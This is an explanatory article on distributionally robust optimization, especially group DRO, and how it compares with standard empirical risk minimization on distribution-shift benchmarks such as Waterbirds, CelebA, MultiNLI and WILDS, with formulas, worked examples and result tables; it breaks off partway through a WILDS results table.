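# How distributionally robust training performs on distribution-shift benchmarks

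## Standard training, robust training and how benchmarks compare them

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of examples a machine-learning model is trained on and the distribution of examples it makes predictions about. For example, a tumor detector trained on slides from three hospitals may be used in a fourth, or a toxic-comment filter may be applied to more comments about a minority that was rare in its training data. Accuracy often falls under such shifts, and it can fall steeply for one group while the average hardly changes. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a family of training methods meant to limit this loss of accuracy. Standard training minimizes average error on the training data, whereas DRO minimizes error under the worst distribution in a set that the designer chooses beforehand. Researchers have compared the two on public benchmarks, and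 interpreting their results requires knowing the formulas, the kinds of shift involved and something about what makes a comparison fair.

### The training objectives

Write $\ell(\theta;(x,y))$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an input $x$ with correct label $y$. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Standard training goes by the name empirical risk minimization (ERM) and picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $N$ training examples:

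$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

Standard training weights every example equally, so a group's influence is proportional to its size. That size can be an accident of how the data were collected. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives the example of patients grouped by which medical tests they received. Each group's share of the data reflects how often doctors ordered that combination of tests, which changes as clinical practice changes.

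DRO replaces the single training distribution with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$, the set of distributions over which it takes the worst case:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

How DRO behaves depends largely on $\mathcal{Q}$. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, DRO is the same as ERM. If it is very wide, DRO prepares the model for distributions that will never occur. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, raised this objection to sets that contain every distribution within some distance of the training distribution, and used prior knowledge about groups to build a narrower set.

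Their version is group DRO. Suppose the training data are a mixture of $m$ labelled groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$. The uncertainty set is every possible mixture of them:

$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_gP_g\ :\ q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g=1\Big\}.$$

This set is infinite, yet its worst member is always a single group. The expected loss under a mixture is just the weighted average of the group losses, $\sum_g q_gL_g(\theta)$, where $L_g$ is the expected loss on group $g$. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals the largest term when all the weight sits there. (If two groups tie for worst, mixtures of those two are equally bad, but no worse.) So

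$$\max_{q}\sum_{g}q_gL_g(\theta)=\max_{g}L_g(\theta),$$

and group DRO comes down to minimizing the loss of the worst group. Training needs a group label on every example. At test time the model sees only the input.

The group with the highest loss may just be the hardest to predict. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) point out in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* that with squared error, the noisiest group can dominate the maximum even if the model already predicts it about as well as any model could. One remedy is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss that any model in the class achieves on that group, then minimize the largest difference. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2024) give an algorithm for this in *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, but it requires first estimating the lowest achievable loss for every group.

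Often nobody has recorded groups at all. Two other uncertainty sets do without them by reweighting single examples, and Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, state both for a training set with losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_N$. The first is CVaR DRO, after conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. For a chosen fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

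$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CVaR}}=\max_{q}\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i\ell_i\ :\ 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha N},\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i=1\Big\}.$$

No example may carry more than $1/\alpha$ times its ordinary share. The worst weights therefore go to the highest losses, each at the cap, until the weight runs out, and the objective becomes the average loss over the worst-scoring fraction $\alpha$. With ten examples and $\alpha=0.2$, the two worst examples get weight one half each and the other eight get nothing. The same quantity equals

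$$\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)\Big\},$$

which is convenient because ordinary stochastic gradient descent can then train $\theta$ and the single extra number $\eta$ together. At the optimum $\eta$ is the cutoff between losses that count and losses that do not.

Chi-square DRO limits the total amount of reweighting instead of capping each weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi^2}=\max_{q}\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i\ell_i\ :\ \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Nq_i-1)^2\le\rho,\ q_i\ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i=1\Big\}.$$

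The left side of the constraint is the chi-square distance from equal weights, and $\rho$ is the radius of the set. The worst-case weights increase linearly with the loss above a cutoff, whereas CVaR's weights jump from zero to the cap. Some definitions of the distance omit the factor ½, so a radius of 1 in the formula above is a radius of 2 under those definitions.

CVaR at level $\alpha$ protects an unlabelled group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data, because the average loss on the worst share $\alpha$ of examples is at least as high as the group's average loss. For chi-square DRO, the uncertainty set must extend to a distance of $(1-\alpha)/(2\alpha)$ to include the distribution that puts all its weight evenly on such a group. This distance is 0.5 for half the data and 4.5 for a tenth. But a set large enough to protect one tenth of the data also covers every other tenth, including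 one made up mostly of mislabelled examples. The set can be much smaller if the groups are labelled.

### Two models and one weight update

Suppose one group makes up 90% of the data and another 10%, and two models are on offer.

| | Loss on the 90% group | Loss on the 10% group | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.365 | 0.50 |

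ERM picks A, since its average loss of $0.9\times0.2+0.1\times1.0=0.28$ is below B's $0.9\times0.35+0.1\times0.5=0.365$. Group DRO picks B. Either choice can be right, depending on how common the small group is in future data. If it stays at 10%, A has the lower average loss. The two averages are equal when the small group makes up about 23% of the data, and above that share B has the lower average loss.

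Real training searches over millions of parameters, and minimizing a maximum takes more care than minimizing an average. One could step each time on whichever group currently has the highest loss, but Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of that kind unstable in some settings. Their online algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group and moves the weights gradually. With batches of examples, one step goes like this:

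1. Compute the current loss $L_g$ of each group.
2. Multiply each weight by an exponential of the loss: $q_g\leftarrow q_g\exp(\eta_qL_g)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Renormalize, dividing all the weights by their sum so that they again add up to 1.
4. Take a weighted gradient step on the model: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\sum_gq_g\nabla L_g(\theta)$.

(In the algorithm as Sagawa and colleagues state it, each step draws one group at random and one example from that group, so only one weight changes before the renormalization.)

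Suppose the weights start equal at 0.5 and the current model is A. With a step size of 1, the large group's weight becomes $0.5\times e^{0.2}=0.611$ and the small group's becomes $0.5\times e^{1.0}=1.359$. Dividing by their sum, 1.970, gives 0.31 and 0.69. The next gradient step then gives the small group 69% of the weight, where ERM would give it 10%. A step size of 1 is large, however. At 0.01, a common default, the same update moves the weights only to 0.498 and 0.502, and reaching 0.31 and 0.69 would take a hundred such steps if the losses stayed the same. In practice the losses change. As the model improves on the small group, that group's weight grows more slowly, and if the large group's loss becomes the higher of the two, the large group's weight rises again.

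When the loss is convex in the parameters, the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over $T$ steps approaches the best possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so this result does not cover most of the models in the benchmarks. The extra computation took under 5% of running time in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

A simpler approach might be to fix the weights in advance, for example by counting both groups equally. This would work just as well in the example above, where A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.425 under equal weights. For convex problems, there is always some set of fixed weights for which the group DRO solution is a minimizer of the weighted loss, although finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex problems, such weights may not exist. For example, three models might have group losses of (0.2,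 1.0), (1.0, 0.2) and (0.65, 0.65). The third has by far the lowest worst-group loss, but under any fixed weights one of the first two has a weighted loss of 0.6 or less, which is below the third's 0.65. Sagawa and colleagues prove the general point with a similar counterexample.

### Three kinds of shift

The benchmarks differ most in how the test data relate to the training groups. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, describes all data as a mixture of domains $P_d$, such as hospitals, cameras or demographic groups. The domain weights differ between the training distribution, $\sum_dq_d^{\text{train}}P_d$, and the test distribution, $\sum_dq_d^{\text{test}}P_d$.

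In subpopulation shift, every domain in the test data was also present in training, and only the proportions change. The usual aim is low error on the worst domain. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides this kind of shift further using attributes, which are properties of an example other than its label, such as the background of a photograph or the sex of a patient. An attribute may have a spurious correlation with the label, which holds in training but fails at test time. Some attribute values or some labels may be rare in training. The paper also includes attribute values with no training examples, which Koh and colleagues' stricter definition of subpopulation shift excludes.

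Domain generalization means testing on domains that were absent from training. For example, the training slides come from some hospitals and the test slides from another. The usual measure is average performance on the new domain. Shift over time means training on earlier data and testing on later data. Later years can also count as unseen domains. Koh and colleagues treat them this way in a satellite-image dataset, which is a hybrid because the test images come from after a cutoff year but cover the same regions as the training images. Shift over time also tends to involve concept drift, a change in the relation between input and label. If hospitals revise the definition of a diagnosis, for example, the correct label for the same patient record can change.

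Group DRO has a guarantee for only one of these cases, when the test distribution is a mixture of the training groups. If the worst training group has expected loss 0.5, then every such mixture has expected loss at most 0.5, by the weighted-average argument above. Freni and colleagues prove the equivalence for three measures of error, and their guarantee covers test distributions inside the convex hull of the training distributions, meaning the set of their mixtures. A new hospital with a different scanner is generally not a mixture of the old hospitals, so its loss could be 0.5 or 5 without contradicting the theorem. The same is true of next year's data if a trend continues past the range of earlier years, or if labels change their meaning. Group DRO may still help in these cases, because a model that performs about equally well on all the training hospitals might rely on features that also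 work elsewhere, but that hypothesis needs experimental testing.

The guarantee extends further if the inputs have the same distribution in every environment and only their relation to the outcome varies. Freni and colleagues' version that measures loss against the best achievable predictor then also covers new environments whose true prediction function is a weighted average of the training environments' functions. In real shifts across hospitals or years, the distribution of the inputs usually changes too.

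Several proposals change the uncertainty set. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) allows negative mixture weights, which extends the set past the training groups, though some of the resulting "distributions" assign negative probability to examples and correspond to no possible data. The set of mixtures also misses shifts within a group. For example, a group of "female patients" may contain older women at test time than in training, even though every group proportion is unchanged. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) addresses such shifts by adding a second uncertainty set around each group. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) instead argues that the set of all mixtures can be too cautious and has no parameter for shrinking it, as $\alpha$ and $\rho$ do for the other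 two objectives.

Even for plain subpopulation shift, the theorem has a further limit, because it concerns expected loss on each group's true distribution and training uses only a sample from it. A group with a few dozen examples can have a tiny training loss and a large test loss. This was the main difficulty in the first group DRO experiments on images and text.

### What a fair comparison has to fix

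If a paper reports that group DRO beats ERM by three points, the gain may come from the objective or from a few choices unrelated to it.

Learning rate, regularization and length of training can matter more than the loss function, so a method tuned with fifty trials has an advantage over one tuned with five. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) gave every algorithm a random search of 20 trials for each test domain, and Yang and colleagues gave every algorithm 16. Koh and colleagues generally tuned the hyperparameters for ERM, reused them for group DRO and left the group DRO step size at 0.01. This approach is transparent and takes little compute, but it tends to favor ERM, so if group DRO performs slightly worse than ERM under this rule, that is only weak evidence against group DRO.

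Model selection, the choice of hyperparameters and stopping point by a score on validation data, raises a harder problem. In ordinary machine learning the validation data resemble the test data. Under shift they may not, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm for domain generalization is incomplete until it comes with a selection rule. They compare three:

- Hold out part of each training domain and pick the model with the best pooled accuracy, which assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
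- Leave out one training domain at a time, average the accuracy over the left-out domains, and retrain on everything with the winning settings.
- Choose on data from the test domain itself. They call this an oracle, restrict it to 20 looks with no early stopping, and do not accept it as a valid benchmark result.

Koh and colleagues use a fourth arrangement, a validation set from domains that appear in neither the training data nor the test data, such as photographs from a separate set of wildlife cameras. They found that it worked about as well as validation data from the training domains, or better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the training domains more useful, so neither choice can be assumed better in advance. Koh and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because their own datasets tend to have many more domains.

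The score used to select a model matters as much as the data. Choosing a group DRO model by average validation accuracy can lose the worst-group accuracy that the training was meant to improve. In Yang and colleagues' tests on six datasets without group labels, stopping at the best overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy an average of 15 points below that of the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the best worst-class accuracy reduced the gap to 1.8 points. ERM also benefits from a good selection score. An ERM model selected by worst-group accuracy uses group labels, even though its training loss does not, so a comparison should give each method the same group information.

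Studies define the groups in group DRO differently, so poor results with one set of groups are weak evidence about another. Sagawa and colleagues form one group for each combination of attribute and label, such as "waterbird on land". When Yang and colleagues withhold the attributes, their group methods use the classes as groups instead, and a row marked "GroupDRO" in their main results is then DRO over classes. Koh and colleagues use hospitals as the groups for tumor slides, and the method concentrates on whichever training hospital has the highest loss. Other studies estimate the groups by clustering. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), for example, selects its group-based baselines by worst-group validation accuracy, using true groups where they exist and estimated groups elsewhere.

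The most common metric is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over the groups on which a model is evaluated, or $\min_g\text{acc}(\theta,D_g)$ in the notation of *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026). It closely matches the aim of group DRO, but training minimizes a loss while the metric counts errors. It is also noisy. With 100 test examples in a group and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 points, and taking the minimum over many small groups tends to select those whose measured accuracy is low by chance. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) reports that with many groups, tuning on the average of the three worst gave better worst-group accuracy at test time than tuning on the single worst. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. This means that more of their positive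 predictions were false alarms in the worst case, which could be decisive when choosing a model for a medical test.

Other benchmarks compare in-distribution (ID) performance, on held-out data like the training data, with out-of-distribution (OOD) performance, on data from the shifted distribution. The shift gap is a model's OOD accuracy minus its ID accuracy. A method can bring this gap closer to zero by getting worse in-distribution. A model with 90% ID and 70% OOD accuracy has a gap of −20 points, while one with 72% and 70% has a gap of −2 points but is no more accurate on either distribution. The gap also mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the test domain. For example, Koh and colleagues note that wheat heads are harder to detect in photographs of densely planted fields, whatever data the model was trained on. Where they have enough data, they therefore train a second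 model partly on the test domains and evaluate both models on the same test images.

Finally, the benchmarks differ in how they use random seeds. Two runs of the same code can differ by several points, depending on the initial weights and the order of the examples. Yang and colleagues select the hyperparameters once and rerun the winner with three seeds. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeat the entire study three times, including the hyperparameter search and data splits, so their error bars also reflect chance variation in the search. This required training 45,900 networks. Koh and colleagues typically use three seeds but use ten for the tumor slides, where ERM's accuracy on the unseen hospital has a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs. With three runs per method, a three-point difference on that dataset would be very weak evidence that one method is better.

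## The first group DRO experiments on images and text

Sagawa and colleagues trained image and text classifiers with group DRO and reported worst-group accuracies 10 to 40 percentage points above those of ERM. The gains depended on regularization, any technique that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Later benchmarks test whether similar gains appear on other data.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

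All three datasets contain a spurious correlation, and each group is one combination of attribute and label.

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of forests or of oceans and lakes. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background, so a model that used only the background would be right 95% of the time.

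CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits labeled for many traits. The task here is to predict whether the person has blond hair, and the attribute is gender. In the training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, according to counts in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025).

The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Crowdworkers tended to use these words when they wrote contradictions. As a result, 76% of the training pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the other training pairs.

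| Dataset | Training examples | Groups | Smallest group | Its size in training | Its size in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 4 | waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 4 | blond men | 1,387 | 180 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 6 | entailment with negation | 1,521 | 886 |

The Waterbirds test set is different because its makers could produce as many rare combinations of bird and background as they liked. They split each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, then computed average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data.

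### Why group DRO alone changed little

The experiments started from pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. Sagawa and colleagues tuned the learning rate for ERM and reused it for group DRO. With default regularization and long training (300 passes over the data on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI), both methods reached at least 99% training accuracy even in the worst group. On test data, both did well on average but much worse in the worst group.

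This follows from the objective. If a network is large enough to fit every training example, the loss of every group approaches zero. The weighted sum $\sum_g q_gL_g$ is then close to zero whatever the weights are, and the exponential update multiplies each weight by about $e^0=1$, so no group is upweighted much. An ERM model that fits every training example has already minimized the worst-group training loss, and it does poorly on rare groups only when tested on new examples. For example, it can memorize the 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning to recognize waterbirds in new images with land backgrounds.

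*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a similar problem with classifiers that had already finished ordinary training. Their losses were often so low that group DRO hardly changed the classifiers.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of the argument for linear models with more parameters than examples and a squared-error loss. Every gradient step is a combination of the training inputs, however the examples are weighted, so training can only move the parameters within the space those inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits all the labels. ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO must all end at that point if they reach zero training error. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural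 networks, and show that a penalty on the parameters makes no real difference unless it clearly worsens the fit to the training data. In a small test on six images of handwritten digits, the three methods converged to the same parameters without a penalty and with a weak one, but not with a penalty a hundred times stronger.

The theory assumes unlimited training time and networks that behave almost linearly, so real networks can deviate from it.

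### Adding regularization

Sagawa and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. The first was a stronger L2 penalty, which adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss to discourage large parameters. They raised $\lambda$ from its default of 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The second was early stopping. They trained the image networks for one pass over the data and the text network for three.

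| Regularization | Dataset | Average accuracy, ERM | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
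| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under a strong penalty, a model cannot fit every training example. ERM's errors fell on the rare groups, which contribute little to the average, and its worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Much of group DRO's advantage carried over to new images because the penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalty strengths, but none did better than no penalty, and only early stopping helped.

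The next table uses the same numbers to separate the effects of the two ingredients. It shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, relative to ERM with standard regularization. It uses the L2 penalty results for the image datasets and the early stopping results for MultiNLI.

| Dataset | Group DRO alone | Regularization alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | +16.9 | −38.7 | +24.6 |
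| CelebA | 0.0 | −3.3 | +45.6 |
| MultiNLI | +0.7 | +0.3 | +12.0 |

On CelebA and MultiNLI, almost all of the gain comes from combining group DRO with extra regularization. Regularization creates a trade-off between groups, and the objective determines which groups benefit. Waterbirds is a partial exception, since group DRO gained 16.9 points there without extra regularization, although the paper's text reports no improvement in this setting.

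Comparing the methods at equal regularization would exaggerate the benefit of group DRO. It beats ERM by 63 points on Waterbirds under the strong penalty, largely because the penalty badly hurts ERM's performance. The range of 10 to 40 points matches a fairer comparison, described below, in which each method uses its own best setting.

Later experiments support the need for regularization, but the best settings vary. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reran group DRO on these three datasets and on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. When neither early stopping nor strong weight decay (a close relative of the L2 penalty) was allowed, worst-group accuracy was 10.3 points lower on average. But the best group DRO model on CelebA used early stopping with very weak weight decay. *STaR-DRO* (2026) tests a related reweighting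 method on a language model with three billion parameters, where raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced validation loss for all nine groups. Regularization also needs to be tuned together with the learning rate. In *Rank2Replace* (2026), raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 improved group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 53.4% to 58.2% at one learning rate but lowered it from 58.3% to 49.3% at a rate ten times higher.

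### The group-size adjustment

Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalize worse than large ones. In the Waterbirds model, accuracy in the smallest group fell by 15.4 points between training and test, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to each group's training loss that depends on its number of examples $n_g$:

$$\min_\theta\max_g\Big\{\hat L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}.$$

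Here $\hat L_g$ is the average training loss in group $g$, and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C=2$, the best value on the Waterbirds validation set, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The small group can thus remain the "worst" group, and keep receiving weight, after its training loss falls below the large group's. The same term would not affect ERM training, since it would only add a constant to the average loss.

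The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where generalization differed less across groups, the gain was only 1.1 points. Setting $C=4$ on Waterbirds overcorrected and worsened performance on the large groups.

### Comparison with importance weighting and better-tuned ERM

Importance weighting fixes the groups' weights in advance, here by drawing training examples from every group with equal probability. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with ERM and group DRO, and chose each method's penalty strength and stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy. On the image datasets, they also chose among six values of $C$ for group DRO at one penalty strength, so they tuned it somewhat more than the other two methods.

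A year later Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random hyperparameter combinations for each method and ran each combination five times. They also tested subsampling, which discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. The table shows worst-group accuracy in both studies.

| Dataset | Study | ERM | Equal sampling | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
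| Waterbirds | Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7 | 88.0 | – | 91.4 |
| Waterbirds | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | Sagawa and colleagues | 47.8 | 83.3 | – | 88.9 |
| CelebA | Idrissi and colleagues | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | Sagawa and colleagues | 66.4 | 64.8 | – | 77.7 |
| MultiNLI | Idrissi and colleagues | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |

In the 2020 results, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was higher than ERM's by 27.7 points on Waterbirds, 41.1 on CelebA and 11.3 on MultiNLI, while its average accuracy was lower by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points. On the two image datasets, equal sampling achieved most of the gain, and the worst-case objective added only 3.4 and 5.6 points. The accuracies being compared have standard deviations of 1.1 to 2.8 points from the size of the test groups alone, so the evidence that group DRO beats equal sampling on images is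 not strong. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM, apparently because it overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others.

Better tuning of ERM removes most of group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds. Idrissi and colleagues' ERM reaches 85.5% there, 1.6 points below group DRO and well within group DRO's standard deviation of 3.4 between runs. On CelebA the difference shrinks to 7.2 points. Subsampling does best on Waterbirds, although it trains on just 224 images. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) still lists the 2020 figures as group DRO's baselines.

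The evidence for the worst-case objective is strongest on MultiNLI, where group DRO beats tuned ERM by 10.4 points and the next best method by 8.4. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too blunt for this dataset. Negation words appear in only about 7% of the training pairs, so a good model still has to learn a lot from the rest, and subsampling would keep about 9,000 of the 206,175 pairs. Group DRO can instead give the rare groups only as much extra weight as their losses require.

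Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, examined where in the network group DRO's gain over ERM arises. On the worst Waterbirds group, their ERM model scored 68.8% and their group DRO model 90.6%. They then froze both networks and refitted only the last layer, using validation data with equal numbers from every group. ERM rose to 91.1%, while group DRO was at 90%. After the same refit on their other datasets, no robust method beat ERM by more than one or two points. ERM had evidently learned to represent the birds well enough, but its last layer relied too much on the background. This also makes it less surprising that such different methods reach similar accuracies on Waterbirds.

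### Conditions that favored group DRO

Conditions in these experiments were nearly ideal for group DRO. The spurious correlations were strong, and the researchers knew about them beforehand, because they had built one into Waterbirds and had chosen which attributes to study in CelebA and MultiNLI. The test groups were the same as the training groups, which is the case group DRO's guarantee covers.

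Every training and validation example also had a group label. Idrissi and colleagues found that choosing models by average validation accuracy, which doesn't need group labels, lowered worst-group accuracy by 14.9 points for group DRO and 15.6 for ERM. The Waterbirds validation set was unusually helpful for tuning because it had 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. At the training proportions, it would have had about 13. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would be harder and noisier on a skewed validation set.

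Group DRO still helped when the group labels were imperfect. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM under the same penalty. Methods that use no group labels have since come close to the 2020 figures. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA.

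High accuracy on Waterbirds may not carry over to other datasets, even within this favorable setting. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared the scores of robust methods across benchmarks and found only a mild correlation between scores on Waterbirds and CelebA. Scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, another image dataset, were negatively correlated, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++.

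## WILDS: ten datasets with shifts found in real applications

The three datasets in the first group DRO experiments had strong spurious correlations that the researchers knew about beforehand. WILDS, a benchmark from Koh and colleagues, collects shifts that occur when models are deployed, such as a new hospital, a new wildlife camera or satellite images from later years. Group DRO clearly beat ERM on only one of its ten datasets, CivilComments, where simple resampling achieved nearly all of the same gain. Group DRO was clearly worse than ERM on four others.

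### The datasets

| Dataset | Task | Training groups for group DRO | Test data | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal species in a photo | 243 cameras | 48 new cameras | Macro F1 |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumor tissue in a small piece of a lymph node slide | 3 hospitals | 1 new hospital | Accuracy |
| RxRx1 | Identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments some cells received | 33 experimental batches | 14 new batches | Accuracy |
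| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict 128 kinds of biological activity for a molecule | 44,930 scaffolds | 43,793 new scaffolds | Average precision |
| GlobalWheat | Locate wheat heads in photos of fields | 18 imaging sessions in Europe | 21 sessions in Australia and North America | Accuracy, averaged over sessions |
| CivilComments | Decide whether an online comment is toxic | 4 combinations of toxicity and mention of Black identity | Comments on other articles | Accuracy in the worst of 16 groups |
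| FMoW | Classify land use in a satellite image | Years before 2013 | The same regions from 2016 on | Accuracy in the worst region |
| PovertyMap | Estimate a village's wealth from a satellite image | 13–14 African countries | 4–5 new countries | Correlation with true wealth, urban or rural, whichever is lower |
| Amazon | Predict the star rating from a review's text | 1,252 reviewers | 1,334 new reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
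| Py150 | Predict the next token of Python code | 5,477 code repositories | 2,471 new repositories | Accuracy on class and method names |

The first five are domain generalization problems, and their metrics are averages. (A scaffold is a cluster of molecules with a similar structure. Macro F1 is the average of per-species scores based on false alarms and missed animals, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.) CivilComments is the only pure case of subpopulation shift. The last four are hybrids, with test domains that are at least partly new and scores that also depend on a difficult part of the test data.

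Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which the shift substantially lowers ERM's performance. Where they could, they checked that the test data were not simply harder. On RxRx1, for example, ERM scored 29.9% on new batches, but 39.8% when it was trained with half of the test images in place of some of the training images. They left out a dataset of police stops in New York because it failed this kind of check. Predictions there were worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops, and training only on the worst-off groups did not help. The labels for those groups were probably noisier, and reweighting cannot fix noisy labels.

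### How the comparison worked

Each dataset has one fixed model architecture. Most of the image datasets use a ResNet or DenseNet, the two text datasets use DistilBERT (a small language model), and the molecule, wheat photo and code datasets each use a specialized network.

WILDS uses a separate OOD validation set to choose hyperparameters and the stopping point. In GlobalWheat, the training photos come from Europe and the validation photos from Asia and Africa. In Camelyon17, the validation data come from a fourth hospital, and selecting models on them gave ERM a test accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 65.8% when selecting on validation data from the training hospitals. CivilComments has no separate validation domains. Its validation comments have the same distribution as its training comments, and WILDS selects models by worst-group accuracy.

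Most datasets have three runs, but CivilComments has five and Camelyon17 has ten. PovertyMap has one run on each of five different splits of the countries.

Group DRO generally reused ERM's hyperparameters, except on OGB-MolPCBA, where dropout, a form of regularization, was chosen separately for each method. Group DRO training also sampled equally from all groups, whatever their size. This leaves the worst-group objective unchanged and makes training more stable, but a camera with a handful of photos then appears as often as one with thousands.

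### Results on the ten datasets

The table gives the results for ERM and group DRO, with standard deviations across runs in parentheses. The last column is the standard error of the difference, calculated from those deviations and the number of runs.

| Dataset | ERM, in-distribution | ERM, shifted data | Group DRO, shifted data | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 47.0 | 31.0 (1.3) | 23.9 (2.1) | −7.1 | 1.4 |
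| Camelyon17 | 93.2 | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) | −1.9 | 3.1 |
| RxRx1 | 39.8 | 29.9 (0.4) | 23.0 (0.3) | −6.9 | 0.3 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 34.4 | 27.2 (0.3) | 22.4 (0.6) | −4.8 | 0.4 |
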